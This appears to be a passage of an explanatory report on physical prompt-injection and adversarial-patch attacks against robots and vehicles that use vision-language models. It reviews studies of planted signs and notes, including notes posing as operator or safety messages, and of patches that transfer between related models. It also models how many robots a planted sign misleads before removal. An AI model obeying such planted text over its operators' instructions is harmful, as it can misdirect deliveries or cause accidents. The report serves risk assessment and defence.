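The attacker in *CHAI* can't know exactly what picture a robot will take, so Burbano and colleagues designed signs to work on many pictures. A language model proposed short phrases, and a program tested them on the target model. The program then searched for the combination of phrase and colours that worked on the most images. The images showed the same kind of scene from different positions, so a sign that worked from only one spot would score badly.

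Researchers compared signs made for a single image with signs made for many. GPT-4o had to choose between an empty rooftop and a crowded one for an emergency landing, using an image from a drone's camera. Signs made for one image succeeded 84% of the time on that image, compared with 73% for signs made for many. On new images, with the same model, the single-image signs succeeded only 48% of the time, while the signs made for many images succeeded 71% of the time.

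A study that designs each sign for the picture it is tested on overstates the danger to passing robots. This problem affects *CHAI*'s main figures less than most. Still, its new images came from the same kinds of scene, and the researchers knew both the robot's task and its standing instructions. The signs also misled InternVL less often on new images. In a task where a drone searches for a police car, their success rate against InternVL fell from 93% on the images used to design the sign to 67% on new ones, while their rate against GPT-4o barely changed.

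Small changes in a sign's appearance could decide whether a model followed it. In one driving scene, GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign reading "Proceed", but went ahead when the researchers changed only the sign's colours. In the landing task, GPT-4o followed signs in plain colours 26% of the time and signs with optimised colours 73% of the time. When the researchers afterwards added simulated rain to the images, it still followed the optimised signs 72% of the time.

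Adversarial patches did much worse. Burbano and colleagues tried them in the landing task against a different model, LLaVA-1.6. A patch that filled 5.5% of the image succeeded 10% of the time. One that filled 64% succeeded only 40% of the time, and an object that size would attract attention in a corridor.

These results all come from separate still images. Burbano and colleagues also flew a simulated drone through a complete landing, with its altitude, angle and lighting changing during the descent. The drone had to choose between two neighbouring rooftops, one clear and one covered in debris. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear roof. With a sign on the debris-covered roof, it landed there in 92% of runs. The paper does not state which model chose the roof. Of the team's results, this is the closest to a pass success rate, because it counts where the drone landed and not what the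 model answered about one image. The test still favoured the attacker, because the drone was looking for somewhere to land and the sign was directly relevant to that choice.

### Cars that remember a sign

A robot may also retain information from one picture to the next. The best evidence on how this affects an attack comes from ordinary cars. Many new cars have a camera system that recognises traffic signs and displays them to the driver. These systems are much simpler than a VLM and can't follow written directions, but they capture many images of the same sign as the car approaches it.

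For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent car models from major brands. They don't say which cars they used, but name five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry. Two of the cars could recognise STOP signs, three could recognise 25 mph speed limits, and one could recognise both.

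The researchers tested hiding attacks, in which stickers on a genuine sign are meant to stop the car from detecting it. They reproduced three published methods and computed each pattern against two publicly available detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. That gave six patterns for each of the five pairings of car and sign, or 30 combinations. They tested each combination in three runs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign. Every car recognised the unaltered signs on every run.

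Only 2 of the 30 combinations succeeded, an overall success rate of 6.7%. Both hid the STOP sign from the same car on all three runs, and the other 28 failed every time. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 52% when patterns were transferred from one model to another. Those published rates also poorly predicted which method would work on a real car. The method with the highest rate, 90%, failed against every car, while one with a rate of 19% produced one of the two successes.

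Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars they tested remembered signs. They showed a stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the sign's location. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there and forgot it only after passing that location, however long the wait. The fourth had already forgotten the sign after 20 seconds, the shortest wait tested.

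For a car with this kind of memory, stickers have to hide the sign throughout the approach. If the car detects the sign for even a second, it remembers it and the attack fails. An appearing attack, in which a poster makes the car detect a sign that is not there, needs only one brief success because the car then remembers the false sign.

Wang and colleagues think memory may be a major reason so many of the hiding attacks failed. It can't be the whole reason, because the car without a memory also recognised its STOP sign on every run, despite all six patterns. The manufacturers do not publish how their systems work, so the researchers could not find out what protected that car, or why another was so easy to fool.

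They then calculated what memory would do to the published attacks. They divided the approach into *m* stretches, each just long enough for a car to memorise a sign, and wrote *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on for the attack's success rate in each stretch:

hiding: *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ

appearing: 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) … (1 − *f*ₘ)

One of the three hiding methods had an average success rate of 57% against the model it was designed for. It worked every time from 25 to 30 metres but only 10% of the time from 5 to 10 metres. With memory taken into account, its success rate fell to 7%, because the car would nearly always detect the sign between 5 and 10 metres.

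Memory can reverse which of two attacks looks more dangerous. One research group published both a hiding attack and an appearing attack. Judged by single frames, the hiding attack was about three times as successful against the model it was designed for. With memory included, the hiding attack's success rate was 45% and the appearing attack's was 88%. These two figures were calculated from measured frame-by-frame rates. Wang and colleagues did not test any appearing attacks on the cars themselves.

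### One success or all of them

A false direction sign in a corridor resembles the appearing attack, because it adds something to the scene. The calculation becomes simpler if every decision has the same chance *q* of going the attacker's way and the robot makes *n* independent decisions while it can read the sign. The chance that at least one decision goes wrong is

*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

and the chance that all of them go wrong is

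*p* = *q*ⁿ

If *q* is 27%, as it was for GPT-4o in the fruit-sorting study, and a robot makes five decisions, an attack that needs at least one success has a 79% chance of working, while an attack that needs all five has a 0.1% chance. The sign, the model and the number of looks are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the robot uses its answers.

One misreading is enough to mislead the hypothetical hospital robot, because it plans its route from the stored entry and has no reason to read the sign again. One error is also enough for any robot that commits to a turn it cannot easily reverse. A robot that reconsiders its course at every step is less vulnerable. If one answer in five sends it left and the other four send it straight on, it may lose only a few seconds. An attacker would need every decision to go wrong to hold such a robot in place for as long as it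 can see the sign.

Many designs would fall between these two. For instance, if the robot acted on the majority of its five answers, the attack would have to succeed on at least three of them, and its chance of misleading the robot would be about 13%.

### Repeated looks at the same sign

Repeated looks at the same sign are not independent, because the wording, the model and the robot's task stay the same, but both formulas assume that they are. Samarakoon and colleagues sent every picture to the model ten times and found that some notes succeeded on every attempt while others never did. Their 27% is therefore largely an average over notes that work and notes that don't, rather than the chance that any particular note will work on the next look. In the car tests, too, each of the 30 combinations succeeded on all three runs or on none.

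Suppose that 27% of signs always work on a certain robot and the rest never do. The chance of success is then 27% for any number of looks, whether the attack needs one success or all of them. In a less extreme case, one sign in three works on 81% of looks and the other two never work, so the average is still 27%. Over five looks, the chance of at least one success is 33% and the chance of five successes is 12%. That gap is much smaller than if each look had an independent 27% chance of success, which would make the figures 79% and 0.1%.

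Whether a sign misleads a robot also depends on the robot's view of it. The single-image signs in *CHAI* often stopped working when the view changed, which suggests that a moving robot gives an unreliable sign some extra chances to work. The success rate also rises as the robot gets closer. In the vehicle tests, signs misled GPT-4o 36% of the time at five metres, 70% at four, 82% at three, 91% at two and 93% at one.

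If a robot makes a decision at each of the five distances, the chance that at least one goes wrong is at least 93%, the highest of these rates, and the chance that all five go wrong is at most 36%, the lowest. These limits hold whether or not the decisions are independent. If they are independent, the chance is more than 99.9% for at least one and 17% for all five. The distance with the highest rate therefore matters most for an attack that needs only one success, and the distance with the lowest rate for an attack that needs all five.

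This also means that a success rate averaged over many signs is hard to turn into a pass success rate. Researchers would need to drive a robot past one sign many times and record every decision on each pass. The simulated drone landing came close, but Burbano and colleagues report only where the drone landed, not the separate decisions that led there.

### How many decisions fit into one pass

The number of decisions depends on how long the robot can read the sign. This is the time in view, and for a robot moving at a steady speed it equals the length of path over which the sign is readable, *L*, divided by the speed, *v*. If the robot makes *r* decisions per second, then

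*n* = *r* × *L* / *v*

Suppose a robot can read a sign over four metres of its path, moves at one metre per second, and has a model that makes a decision every two seconds. The sign is in view for four seconds, so the model makes two decisions in that time. At half the speed, it makes four. If *q* is 27% and the decisions are independent, slowing down raises the chance that the sign misleads at least one decision from 47% to 72%, but lowers the chance that it misleads every decision from 7% to 0.5%. Slowing down near people is a sensible rule for a robot, but it also gives a planted sign more chances to mislead it.

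Many robots would query a VLM less often than that and use a conventional controller to drive in between. If the model makes a decision every ten seconds, only 40% of passes will include one during the four seconds when the sign is readable. Even a sign that worked every time would then mislead at most 40% of passing robots, and one that worked on 27% of decisions would mislead about 11%. Still-image tests don't capture this protection, because the sign is always in the picture when the model answers.

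Some robots make decisions at distance intervals rather than time intervals. SignNav moves in 25-centimetre steps, so it would make at least 16 decisions over four metres at any speed. For ReasonNav, a single reading from close up may determine whether it is misled.

A planted object can also change how many decisions a robot makes while passing it. With the worst slowdown that Han and colleagues measured, a robot that normally makes a decision every two seconds would need more than nine seconds for each one. If it kept moving, it would pass the sign before its next decision, so the sign could influence only one decision. If it stopped to wait, the sign would stay in front of the camera, and its time in view would no longer depend on how fast the robot had been driving.

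## Whether the same object works on robots running different models

A hospital might use delivery robots from one company and cleaning robots from another, and the two may well run different models. A planted object can mislead every passing robot only if it works on all their models. Samarakoon and colleagues tested this fairly directly in their fruit-sorting study by showing the same pictures to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B.

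### Twenty notes and three models

The researchers wrote 20 notes, five each of plain labels, restated rules, false authority messages and contradictions, plus a friendly greeting as a control. They printed each note, placed it just below the row of baskets and photographed it in three arrangements of the table. Each model received each picture with three commands. One named the blue basket as the destination, and another also named the fruit. The third gave the rule that fruit goes in the blue basket, vegetables in the green one and everything else in the red one. The researchers ran every combination ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials.

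An attack counted as successful only if the model made the choice the note called for. The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini and 5.0% on Qwen. The greeting never succeeded, so the wording must have mattered, not just the presence of a piece of paper.

The table gives success rates for each kind of note, as percentages averaged over the three commands.

| Kind of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
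|---|---|---|---|
| Plain label | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restated rule | 7 | 13 | 2 |
| False authority | 72 | 70 | 11 |
| Contradiction | 29 | 35 | 7 |

Notes that posed as messages from an operator, a control system or a safety authority worked best on all three models, although even these rarely succeeded on Qwen. Plain labels never worked, but every command already told the model where the fruit should go, either outright or through the rule, so the model didn't need that information from a label. A false direction sign could still mislead a robot looking for a laboratory in an unfamiliar building, because the robot knows its destination but not the way there.

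The restated rules succeeded 38% of the time on Gemini, 20% on GPT-4o and 6% on Qwen when the command itself contained a rule, and never under the other two commands. Fuller instructions made the models easier to mislead, apparently because the note could replace a rule already in the command.

Rearranging the table made little difference, but the note always stayed in the same place, in plain view of a camera directly overhead. The models answered questions about still photographs of one task, and no robot arm moved. The study is therefore better evidence about how models differ than about how often any of them would make mistakes in a corridor.

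### Noticing a note and obeying it

Samarakoon and colleagues also searched each model's explanation of its choice for references to the note. This let them split the success rate into two parts:

success rate ≈ share of trials in which the model mentions the note × share of those in which it complies

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the note | 35.1% | 52.1% | 24.2% |
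| Complies, if it mentions the note | 76.7% | 56.4% | 20.7% |
| Product | 26.9% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

Attacks succeeded at similar rates on GPT-4o and Gemini, but for different reasons. GPT-4o mentioned the note less often than Gemini but usually obeyed it when it did. Gemini was more likely to refuse, and its explanation explicitly rejected the note in 30% of failed attacks, compared with 11% for GPT-4o. Qwen did well on both counts.

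However, a model can read a note without mentioning it, and the model gave its explanation only after writing down its choice. In some of the trials that look like inattention, it may have read the note and refused to follow it without saying so. The evidence is firmer for the attacks that worked, because the model's explanation referred to the note in 99.9% of them.

### What a mix of models changes

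Suppose a site's robots run several models. If *w*₁ is the share of decisions made by robots running the first model, *q*₁ is a note's success rate on that model, and so on, then the note's average success rate across the site is

*Q* = *w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + *w*₃*q*₃

With equal shares of the three models in the sorting study, *Q* is the average of the three rates. The note that transferred best was written as if it came from the operator, and it averaged 80%. Since no rate can exceed 100%, it must have worked on Qwen at least about 40% of the time. That note would then account for at least two-fifths of all the successful attacks on Qwen, which looked robust on average.

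The success of other notes depended much more on the model. A false calibration notice succeeded 89% of the time on GPT-4o, 82% on Gemini and 3% on Qwen, an average of 58%. A note telling the robot to pick up a carrot instead worked every time on Gemini under two of the three commands, but never on GPT-4o or Qwen. Under those two commands, the carrot note would mislead robots in a third of decisions at the mixed site.

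The carrot note would mislead every decision if the site ran only Gemini, and none if it ran only GPT-4o or only Qwen. A manager who picked one of the three models at random would have a one-in-three chance of complete failure and a two-in-three chance of no failures. Mixing the models would keep the average failure rate at one-third but remove the chance that every decision fails.

Mixing models can also raise the notes' average success rate. Across all 20 notes, the average would be 5% at a site that ran only Qwen and 20.5% at the mixed site. Mixing would also protect much less against the note from the false operator, which misled all three models, than it did against the carrot note.

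### Twelve models behind a pair of glasses

Three models are a small sample. Li and colleagues compared 12 models in tests with smart glasses, using printed instructions in six kinds of task. The abstract gives a highest real-world success rate of 60%, but the results for individual tasks go up to 100%.

Finding the way to an exit is the task closest to what a passing robot does. On this task, the attack's success rate averaged 37% over all 12 models but ranged from 0% to 100%. It never succeeded on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4, but it succeeded 54% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash, 96% on Qwen3-VL-30B and 100% on Qwen3-VL-235B.

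Some of the zeros may understate the risk to a robot, because wrong directions did not count if the model attributed them to the printed text. A person wearing the glasses could take such an answer as a warning, but a robot would still make the wrong turn even if it cited the sign as its reason.

Larger models were generally easier to mislead. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. From one metre away, and across all tasks, the attack succeeded 7% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 26% on the 72B version. For Qwen3-VL, the rate was 29% at 30B and 67% at 235B. One exception was the exit task, where the attack worked 27% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and never on the larger GPT-4o.

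The researchers conclude that stronger reasoning does not necessarily make a model more robust, but they did not test why. A larger model might read small or distant text better, or it might follow instructions more faithfully. Measuring how often models notice a sign separately from how often they obey it could help distinguish these explanations. An operator who upgrades a fleet to a more capable model should not assume that the robots will be harder to mislead.

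Results for Qwen also differ between the two studies. Samarakoon and colleagues found a Qwen3-VL model the hardest of their three to mislead, while two others from the same series were among the easiest in the glasses study. Those two were "thinking" versions, which reason at length before answering, and the tasks and wording also differed. Results for GPT-4o vary just as much, with printed text misleading it 95% of the time on the small vehicle that Ling and colleagues drove, 27% of the time in the sorting study and never in the exit task. A model's name is a poor guide to whether a sign will mislead it unless the task and standing instructions are also known.

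Signs that mislead several models at similar rates in English can mislead some of them far less often in another language. When Ling and colleagues tested their attack in Chinese, French and Spanish, its success rate against GPT-4o fell only from 95% in English to 87% or 88%. The rate fell from 98% to between 19% and 24% against GPT-4 Turbo, and from 92% to between 12% and 18% against Llama 3.2 90B. The researchers attribute the drops to training data that is mostly English. If so, the gap between models may narrow as companies train them on more languages.

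### A sign addressed to all comers

In a simulated city, seven of the ten models that Ling and colleagues tested followed the planted text in at least 95% of navigation trials. But the researchers gave every model the name Nova by default and used that name in the text. The shared name makes the models more like one company's fleet than robots from ten companies, so the success rates may not hold at a mixed site.

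Without this advantage, an order may work on fewer robots. In the small experiment with names, the note addressed to nobody worked on only two of the four systems, and the note addressed to Bob worked on none.

The result for Bob is less informative than it looks, because the note only told the model what to do if its name was Bob. Even a model that obeyed the note exactly would have carried on with its task. The results for Doubao and Gemini are more interesting, because both models ignored the instruction when it was addressed to no one but followed it when it came with a condition they met.

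If the pattern holds, a written order that uses a name reaches only the robots that go by that name, while an order without a name reaches every robot that can read it, but only some models obey. Which models obey also varies between studies. Gemini ignored the unaddressed order about stoplights but followed nearly 30% of the notes in the sorting study, none of which used a robot's own name.

Ordinary direction signs avoid the problem because they aren't addressed to a particular reader, so a false direction sign is the most plausible candidate for an object that works on every robot able to read it. How well such a sign transfers between models is still an open question. Neither the sorting study nor the name experiment tested one, and the exit task in the glasses study used text that told the model what to answer.

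### Printed patterns mostly stay in the family

An adversarial patch has no readable meaning, so it can work on a second model only if that model processes the pattern in a similar way. Most recent tests use vision-language-action models, which developers usually make by further training a public vision-language model on recordings of robots at work. Several robot models can therefore share the same base model.

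Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, computed a patch against a robot model called OpenVLA and pasted it into the simulated camera images of other models, where it covered about 5% of the picture. One of these, built on OpenVLA with a better training method, normally completed 98% of its tasks but completed only 6% with the patch in view. The same method reduced the success rate of π0, a model with a different base, only from 92% to 86%.

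The researchers explain the transfer by comparing how two models represent the same pictures internally. A linear formula applied to one model's visual features accounted for about 65% of the variation in the other's. Suppose a patch shifts the features of the model it was computed on by Δ*z* and those of the other model by Δ*g*. Then, if the formula holds to within a certain error,

‖Δ*g*‖ ≥ *σ*‖Δ*z*‖ − *ε*

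The double bars stand for the size of a shift, *σ* measures how strongly the weakest shifts carry over, and *ε* is an upper limit on how much the error can change when the patch appears. A large shift in one model therefore guarantees some shift in the other if *σ* is not too small and *ε* is not too large. Otherwise the right-hand side is negative and the formula guarantees nothing, which may be the case for OpenVLA and π0. A shift in features also does not necessarily change what the robot does.

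Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, report a patch that transfers more generally. A robot arm's model has to find the arm in the camera image before it can plan a movement, and the patch makes the model mistake the patch for the arm. The patch, computed on one version of OpenVLA, made 11 other models fail 62% of their tasks on average.

That average combines very different results. The three other versions of OpenVLA failed almost every time. Four versions of the UniVLA model failed 74% of the time on average, and four versions of CronusVLA failed 21% of the time, compared with 10% when the patch was random noise. UniVLA descends from the same public VLM as OpenVLA, Prismatic-7B, though the researchers treat it as a different architecture. The method also suits robot arms much better than the robots in this story, because a delivery robot that is basically a box on wheels has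 no arm in view for a patch to imitate.

The role of ancestry is clearest in an experiment by Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*. They computed patches using only public VLMs and no robot model, then tested them on OpenVLA. The table shows how often OpenVLA still completed its tasks.

| Patch in the camera image | Tasks completed |
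|---|---|
| None | 68.8% |
| Random noise | 49.0% |
| Computed on Prismatic-7B, OpenVLA's ancestor | 33.2% |
| Computed on LLaVA-1.5, which has the same language model | 43.8% |
| Computed on PaliGemma, which has a different language model | 48.7% |

The ancestor's patch did the most harm, and the PaliGemma patch did no more harm than a noise patch. Even with the ancestor's patch, more than half of the damage came from having any patch in the picture, perhaps because it could cover something the robot needed to see. Studies that don't also test a meaningless pattern can easily attribute too much of the damage to the computed one.

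Patches computed on a model's ancestor did not always work on the model itself. π0.5, a successor to π0, is descended from PaliGemma, yet patches computed on PaliGemma lowered π0.5's success rate only from 96.6% to 93.6%, while noise lowered it to 94.6%. Pang and colleagues suggest that the patches had little effect because the developers of π0.5 changed much of PaliGemma during training, and because π0.5 produces its movements through a series of small corrections that may smooth out the disturbance. The experiment did not test these two explanations separately.

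All these patches only had to make the robot fail, which is easier than causing one particular wrong choice, as the notes in the sorting study had to. Even so, they hardly worked outside the model family. This fits the car tests, in which stickers computed on public detectors nearly always failed against the cars' own systems. Nearly all the patches were digital. Lu and colleagues tested theirs on a real robot, which failed every time, but they tried only three tasks, three times each.

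### A result that points the other way

In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues found that patches computed for one of three driving models with different designs often worked on the other two. In a simulator, they put the patches on a bus-shelter advertisement beside a pedestrian crossing and on a billboard beside a highway. The patches were meant to make a model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian or turning towards a barrier. The patches succeeded 72% to 86% of the time on the model they were computed for, and 58% to 74% of the time on the other two.

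The researchers define the transfer rate as the success rate on the new model divided by the rate on the original one, and report values from 73% to 91%. Two of their figures do not fit this definition. At the crossing, the pattern computed for the model LeapVAD succeeded 71.7% of the time on LeapVAD and 72.1% on another model, OmniDrive. The transfer rate should therefore be 101%, but the paper reports 85%, apparently because the researchers divided by the rate at which OmniDrive's own pattern succeeded on it. One of the highway figures has the same error.

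Correcting the error makes the transfer look stronger but weakens the paper's explanation for it. The paper says patterns transfer best between LeapVAD and the third model, Dolphins, because both use vision encoders based on CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. With the corrected figures, transfer at the crossing averages 86% between those two, but 91% between LeapVAD and OmniDrive, which has a different kind of encoder.

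A larger problem is that the published tables don't show how often the models recommended the unsafe action with no pattern in view, although the team recorded such drives. If a model did so 40% of the time anyway, a rate of 60% with a transferred pattern would be much less alarming. The tables also lack results for a random pattern, which did much of the damage in the tests by Pang and colleagues. The study is a good reason not to assume that running different models will protect robots, but it doesn't yet outweigh the robot experiments in which patches stopped working on models outside the family.

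### False markers and shared maps

False fiducial markers depend least on which model a robot runs. AprilTags and similar codes come in published families, and every robot that uses a given family decodes the same tag to the same number, whichever VLM it runs and even if it runs none.

Robots running different models may interpret a marker's number differently. Tag 12 might be a loading dock on one company's map and mean nothing on another's. So a false marker is most likely to mislead many robots where they share a map or a convention, such as in a warehouse with a single operator. On a pavement used by several companies, it might affect only one fleet. This is an inference from how the codes work, since the text and patch studies here did not compare false markers across fleets.

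### Shared parts and the monoculture argument

Security specialists call it a software monoculture when most computers run the same program, by analogy with a field of identical crops that a single disease can destroy. Pang and colleagues make a similar argument about robots, calling public VLMs a shared "supply-chain attack surface". A weakness in one popular base model could reappear in robots from unrelated companies.

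Research models share parts. According to *VLM4VLA* (2026), OpenVLA combines the language model Llama 2 with two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, while π0 uses PaliGemma. The paper also tests the Qwen-VL series as a common base for open robot models. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) gives the example of RoboFlamingo and DeeR-VLA, both built on OpenFlamingo. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) reports that SigLIP and DINOv2 have overtaken CLIP as the preferred encoders.

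*Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025) lists much the same components and adds that developers typically leave the language model unchanged or train it only lightly. That could matter because heavy retraining is one suggested reason patches failed on π0.5.

It is much harder to find out what commercial robots run. Fernandez and colleagues note that vehicle manufacturers typically don't disclose their models and that different fleets often use different ones. If delivery companies don't disclose theirs either, outsiders can't tell how many robots on a given pavement share a base model. Some may share the entire model. When two companies send their camera images to the same commercial VLM over the internet, only their standing instructions differ.

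Models that share a component don't necessarily share a weakness. PaliGemma's encoder is based on SigLIP, which is also half of OpenVLA's encoder, yet the patch computed on PaliGemma affected OpenVLA no more than noise did. The monoculture argument is therefore strongest for robots that run the same model or closely related ones, and weaker for robots whose models only have the same type of encoder.

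Critics of the argument have long objected that diversity adds work, because somebody has to test, update and understand every additional system. Diversity also gives an attacker more systems to try. The carrot note would have failed at a site that ran only GPT-4o, but it would have misled some of the robots at the mixed site. Uniformity also has advantages for defenders. Pang and colleagues point out that one set of test patches could serve for every robot whose model derives from the same base.

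The main concern with readable signs is that models from different companies may fail in the same way, because they learn from similar text and are all trained to follow instructions. The note from the false operator misled three models that are not known to derive from the same earlier model. No study has yet convincingly shown a patch doing the same on robots.

Whether to mix models therefore depends on which outcome an operator most wants to avoid. If the worst outcome is every robot stopping in the same corridor on the same morning, using several models offers some protection. If even one diverted blood sample is serious, the operator would do better to test models on its own robots and tasks and use the most resistant one throughout.

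## How many robots are misled before the object is removed

A planted sign that works on most of the models at a site can keep misleading robots until somebody takes it down. The robots' mistakes may lead to its removal. For example, a nurse might complain that blood samples went to the wrong wing, and a technician might then walk the route and find the sign. The total depends on how many robots have to go astray before somebody works out why.

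A simple model with invented inputs can illustrate how many robots are misled before the object is removed. It is not a result from the literature and is useful mainly for showing which inputs matter most.

### A model of the count

Robots pass the sign *λ* times a day, and each pass has a chance *p*, the pass success rate, of misleading the robot. Causes unrelated to the robots' mistakes, such as cleaners, inspectors or the weather, remove the sign at a rate of *μ* per day. Each misled robot also has a chance *d* of leading somebody to find and remove the sign.

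Suppose robots pass 40 times a day and *p* is 25%. The sign then misleads *λp* = 10 robots a day.

Suppose also that routine removal would take 14 days on average if no robot ever gave the sign away, so that *μ* = 1/14, or about 0.07 per day. If one misled robot in 20 leads to removal, *d* is 5%, and removals of this kind happen at a rate of *λpd* = 0.5 per day. The two rates add up to about 0.57 per day. When a sign is equally likely to come down at any moment, however long it has been up, the average wait is one divided by the rate. The mean time in place is therefore

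*T* = 1 / (*μ* + *λpd*) = 1.75 days

At ten robots a day for 1.75 days, the expected number of misled robots is

*N* = *λp* / (*μ* + *λpd*) = 17.5

In this example, a misled robot leads to the sign's removal seven times out of eight, and routine removal accounts for the rest. The number of robots misled varies widely around the average. About half of such signs would mislead 12 robots or fewer, while about 5% would mislead more than 50.

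The table shows what happens when one input changes and the others stay as they were.

| Change | Robots misled | Mean time in place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 1.75 days |
| Traffic doubles to 80 passes a day | 18.7 | 22 hours |
| Traffic falls to 4 passes a day | 8.2 | 8.2 days |
| *p* halves to 12.5% | 15.6 | 3.1 days |
| Routine removal takes 1 day on average | 6.7 | 16 hours |
| *d* rises to 50% | 2.0 | 5 hours |
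| *d* falls to zero | 140 | 14 days |

### Why twice the traffic does not mean twice the harm

Doubling the traffic adds only about one robot to the total. Twice as many robots go astray each day, but they also give the sign away nearly twice as fast. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by *λp* makes this easier to see:

*N* = 1 / (*d* + *μ*/*λp*)

As traffic grows, *μ*/*λp* shrinks towards zero and *N* approaches 1/*d*, which is 20 here. Similarly, rolling a 20-sided die until a particular face comes up takes 20 rolls on average, however often somebody rolls.

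If an operator makes its robots twice as hard to mislead, the total falls only from 17.5 to 15.6, because events that reveal the sign also become half as frequent, so it stays up nearly twice as long. Larger improvements help more. If *p* falls to 1%, the sign misleads about four robots over 11 days, and routine removal usually ends the attack.

Raising *d* helps far more in this example. If somebody traces half of the misled robots back to the sign, the expected number of misled robots is two, and more traffic can't raise that number.

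A sign in heavy traffic still misleads more robots per day, which matters if the site is slow to remove it. If a day passes between the report that identifies the sign and its removal, that day adds about ten misled robots at the original level of traffic and about 20 at double that level. The reassuring result about busy places therefore holds only when removal follows discovery quickly. Removal may be slower on a pavement, where the operator has to ask a council or a property company to take the sign down.

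### Where the model goes wrong

The weakest assumption is that *d* is the same for every misled robot. If nobody connects the mistakes with the sign, *d* is zero and the formula becomes *λp*/*μ*. The sign then misleads 140 robots, and doubling the traffic doubles the total to 280. An attack that makes robots pause for a few seconds might have a *d* close to zero, because nobody investigates a slightly late delivery.

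At the other extreme, the first mistake may be so serious that everyone looks for the cause. If a robot drives down a staircase or into a patient, *d* is close to 100% and the expected number of misled robots is about one. This number does not measure how severe the accident is.

The number of misled robots is therefore a poor measure of harm by itself. Suppose one sign delays each misled robot by ten minutes and has a *d* of 5%, so it misleads 17.5 robots and wastes about three hours. Another delays each robot by 30 seconds and leads to removal only once in 1,000 times, so it misleads 123 robots but wastes only about one hour.

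Staff may also need more than one report before they act. If they dismiss the first two as mapping faults and check only after the third, the sign stays up for 4.6 days and misleads about 46 robots. Something similar could happen if three companies each receive one report and don't share it.

The calculation also assumes that a sign has the same, independent chance of misleading each robot that passes. The experiments suggest that many signs work either nearly always or hardly ever on a given model. Suppose one sign in four misleads every robot and the other three mislead none, so that the average *p* is still 25%. The working sign misleads about 19 robots, close to the limit of 20, and the average over all four signs is 4.8, not 17.5. Using a success rate averaged over many signs can therefore overestimate the expected total and underestimate the total for a sign that works at all, which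 will probably be about 19.

The formula counts misled passes, and the number of robots involved may be far smaller. For example, 40 passes a day could come from four robots that each go by ten times. If the same robot goes wrong every morning, its operator might become suspicious sooner, or might send it for repair and leave the sign in place. An operator might also route its own robots around the place. That protects its fleet but removes one source of reports, and the sign can still mislead other operators' robots.

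A routine inspection removes a false sign only if the inspector recognises it as false, so *μ* is the rate of inspections multiplied by the chance of recognition. A cleaner who walks a corridor every day but has a one-in-14 chance of spotting the notice gives the same *μ* as in the example. A thorough inspection every 14 days would find a sign put up at a random time after seven days on average, compared with 14 days if removals happened at random moments at the same average rate.

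### Robots on pavements and campuses

Published fleet sizes give a rough idea of the traffic, although companies count their robots in different ways. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* reports a fleet of more than 3,000 robots at around 300 locations in eight countries. Musa (2026) reports in *Coco appoints Tyred as UK partner for delivery robot fleet operations* that Coco Robotics has built more than 1,000.

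The number of robots working on a given day can be much smaller than the number deployed. Serve Robotics (2026), another American delivery company, has deployed more than 2,000 robots since 2021, but an average of only 792 made deliveries each day in the second quarter of 2026. That figure includes its hospital robots as well as those on pavements. Together, the active robots were available for 9,809 hours a day, or about 12 hours each.

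A planted sign affects only the robots that pass it. Starship's robots cross roads over 125,000 times a day, or about 400 times per location, but these totals don't show how often robots pass any one spot. A location can be a whole campus or neighbourhood, so the number at a single crossing would be much lower. If the 400 were spread equally over 20 crossings, robots would use each one about 20 times a day.

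A large campus can be busier. At Ohio State University, 125 Avride robots typically make about 1,500 deliveries a day, according to Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026). If each delivery takes a trip out and a trip back, the fleet makes about 3,000 trips a day. Robots would pass along a path used for one trip in 20 about 150 times a day, and could pass a popular restaurant several times as often.

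Traffic also varies in ways the model doesn't include. Ohio State's record was 2,054 deliveries in a day, set the day before a winter storm. Starship estimated that its campus robots had only about seven months of work a year, because students go home. A false sign on an empty campus misleads no robots, but no one reports it either, so it could still be there when term starts.

The company operating the robots can also change. Starship announced in May 2026 that it was turning from American campuses to grocery deliveries, and Avride is taking over at 21 of those campuses. Bowling Green State University switched this autumn after five years with Starship. A planted sign might start or stop working when a new company's robots arrive.

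Filming a path and counting the robots that pass would give *λ* for that spot. Gehrke, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, recorded five days of video at ten places on the campus of Northern Arizona University to study near-collisions with people. The 30 Starship robots there travelled at four miles per hour, or about 1.8 metres per second, so a robot would have about 2.2 seconds to read a sign that is legible over four metres of its path.

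### Hospital corridors and warehouse aisles

Hospital fleets are smaller. Moxi, a robot that carries supplies for hospital staff, works in more than 25 American hospital facilities, according to S&P Global (2026). Serve bought Moxi's maker, Diligent Robotics, in January 2026. It added two hospitals in the first half of the year and extended seven hospital contracts.

Fintool, an investor information service, puts Moxi's total at over 1.25 million deliveries by the time of the purchase. Spread evenly across 25 hospitals over three years, that would be about 46 deliveries a day at each hospital. This is a rough estimate, because the three years are a guess and the number of hospitals has presumably grown.

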